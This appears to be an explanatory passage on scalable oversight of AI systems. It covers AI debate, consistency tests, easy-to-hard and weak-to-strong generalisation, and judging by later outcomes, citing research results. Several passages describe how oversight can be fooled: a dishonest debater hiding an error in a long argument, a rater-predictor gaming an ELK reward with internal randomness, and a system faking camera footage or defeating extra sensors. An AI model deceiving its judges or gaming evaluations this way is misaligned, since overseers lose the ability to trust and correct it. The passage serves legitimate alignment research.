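Debate adds an opponent to answer the critic's objections. Two AI models argue for different answers to the same question, taking turns responding to each other, and a judge chooses the winner, which is rewarded in training. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, which would make telling the truth the best way to win even if the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

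Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

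In these experiments the debaters could quote from the hidden story, and false claims about it were easy to expose. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried tasks without hidden text, including mathematics and logic. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting an AI judge answer the question directly. A debate about strategy would have some documents to quote, but much of it would concern events that haven't happened.

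Long arguments can defeat debate too. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a dishonest debater who makes an argument with many steps, at least one of which is wrong, but nobody can tell which. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere. If the argument has 200 independent steps and each seems 99.5% certain, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. But the same objection would apply to a correct argument of that length, so it doesn't help the judge tell a flawed argument from a correct one.

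A human judge, or an AI judge standing in for one, decides who wins a debate. If the judge prefers confident speakers, training will reward confidence. Researchers could measure this bias in the story experiments because they had the correct answers, but in a debate about a question nobody can check, they would see only which side won.

### Consistency tests

A developer who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still show that a judge has made a mistake. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do this by asking a model several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent.

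Suppose an AI system gives a 40% chance that somebody will break a certain record by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance that somebody will break it by the end of 2028. Anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028, so the second probability can't be lower. If the true probabilities are q₁ and q₂, then q₁ ≤ q₂, and the errors satisfy

|0.40 − q₁| + |0.30 − q₂| ≥ 0.10.

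The two forecasts are therefore wrong by at least 10 percentage points in total. The developer knows this immediately but doesn't know which forecast is worse.

Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies in all three areas they tested. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to that person's criminal record.

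Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A system that gives a 50% chance to every event in the record example is consistent but may be badly wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict when the answers are swapped, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will also prefer A to C. A system that predicts raters' judgments could also pass if those raters are consistently wrong.

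The tests also depend on people to choose the rules. The rule for the record forecasts follows from logic. The bail rule, that an additional crime should never help a defendant, comes from a view about how courts ought to work, although few would dispute it. Rules for advice are more open to dispute. A developer might require a judge to give the same verdict on two plans that differ only in the founder's age, but somebody has to decide that age is irrelevant.

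### From easy items to hard ones

Developers could instead train a judge on items people can check and hope that it applies the same standard to harder ones. In the diamond example, they would use videos in which a weak AI controls the building and its actions are simple enough to follow. Christiano and colleagues considered this strategy plausible but not sufficient, because a judge that reports the truth and one that predicts what raters would say would give identical answers on the easy videos.

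Researchers have looked for other ways to tell a truth-reporter from a rater-predictor. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses situations that look the same on camera but differ in reality. A truth-reporter's answers would vary between these situations while a rater-predictor's would not, so developers could reward answers that vary. However, a rater-predictor could earn this reward without becoming any more truthful, by using the system's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible.

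Experiments can test whether training transfers to harder items. For example, a developer might train a judge on school mathematics and test it on university problems with known solutions. A good result would show that the judge can handle problems harder than those it was trained on. But this test requires problems that somebody can check, so anyone who uses the judge on problems that nobody can check must assume that its training transfers to those as well.

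### Strong models trained on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question: whether a capable model can learn from a less capable teacher without picking up all the teacher's mistakes. A weak model played the part of the human raters. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a weak model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
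2. Have the weak model label new items, including some it gets wrong.
3. Train a strong model on those imperfect labels.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done.

The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieved:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

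If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 72%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, then training on the weak model's labels recovers 12 of the 20 possible percentage points, a score of 60%. A strong model that copied the weak model exactly would score 0%.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when researchers adjusted the training to let it rely more on its own confident answers. Results were much worse for reward models, which predict which chatbot answer people prefer. There, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

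The strong model can outperform its weak teacher because it already has relevant knowledge, and the labels mostly show it which task to perform. If training continues too long, it may also learn the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds that support this, and concludes that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model can outperform the weak one on tasks with numerical outputs by at least the amount they disagree.

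A strong model can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels, which lowers its agreement score. But a worse model would disagree too, so disagreement alone isn't a sign of success. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to distinguish the two cases, but developers wouldn't have those labels for work that raters cannot check.

Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a weak model's mistakes. Future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people think. In that case, human labels could push a strong model to predict its raters' judgments more strongly than GPT-2's labels did.

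### Later outcomes

For some decisions, a developer can evaluate an AI judge by waiting for the outcome instead of relying on raters' opinions. For example, the judge might rate one of two investment plans as better, and the developer could compare their returns after both have run for a year.

Outcomes take time to arrive, and a single outcome is weak evidence of a plan's quality because good plans can fail and bad ones can succeed. Suppose one kind of strategy works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 400 cases of each. A company rarely makes 800 comparable strategic decisions. It also usually carries out only one of the plans it considers, so nobody finds out how the others would have done.

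*RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the delay by simulating the outcome. Before rating an AI system's advice, the evaluator sees a plausible account of what happens after the user follows it. A shopper might be delighted to hear that a television has every feature they want, but would give a lower rating after learning that one is missing. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations, this method produced advice that served users better than ordinary RLHF did. However, if the simulation leaves out a problem with the advice, the evaluator will approve the advice just as an ordinary rater would.

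Real outcomes also need measuring, and an AI system may influence the measurement. If the developers of the diamond guard waited a year and checked the camera again, they would still see the fake. They could install more cameras or send somebody to examine the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues warn that extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. When a system gives advice, the measurement is often the user's own report of how things turned out. A user who left a job on a chatbot's recommendation might say a year later that it was the right choice, without knowing what staying would have been like.

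People also have to decide which outcome counts and when to measure it. A strategy that doubles profits in the first year may ruin the company in the fifth, and a patient may value an extra year of life differently from the doctor who recommended the treatment. Perfect records of the outcomes would give people better information than they had when they first rated the advice, but people would still have to make these choices.
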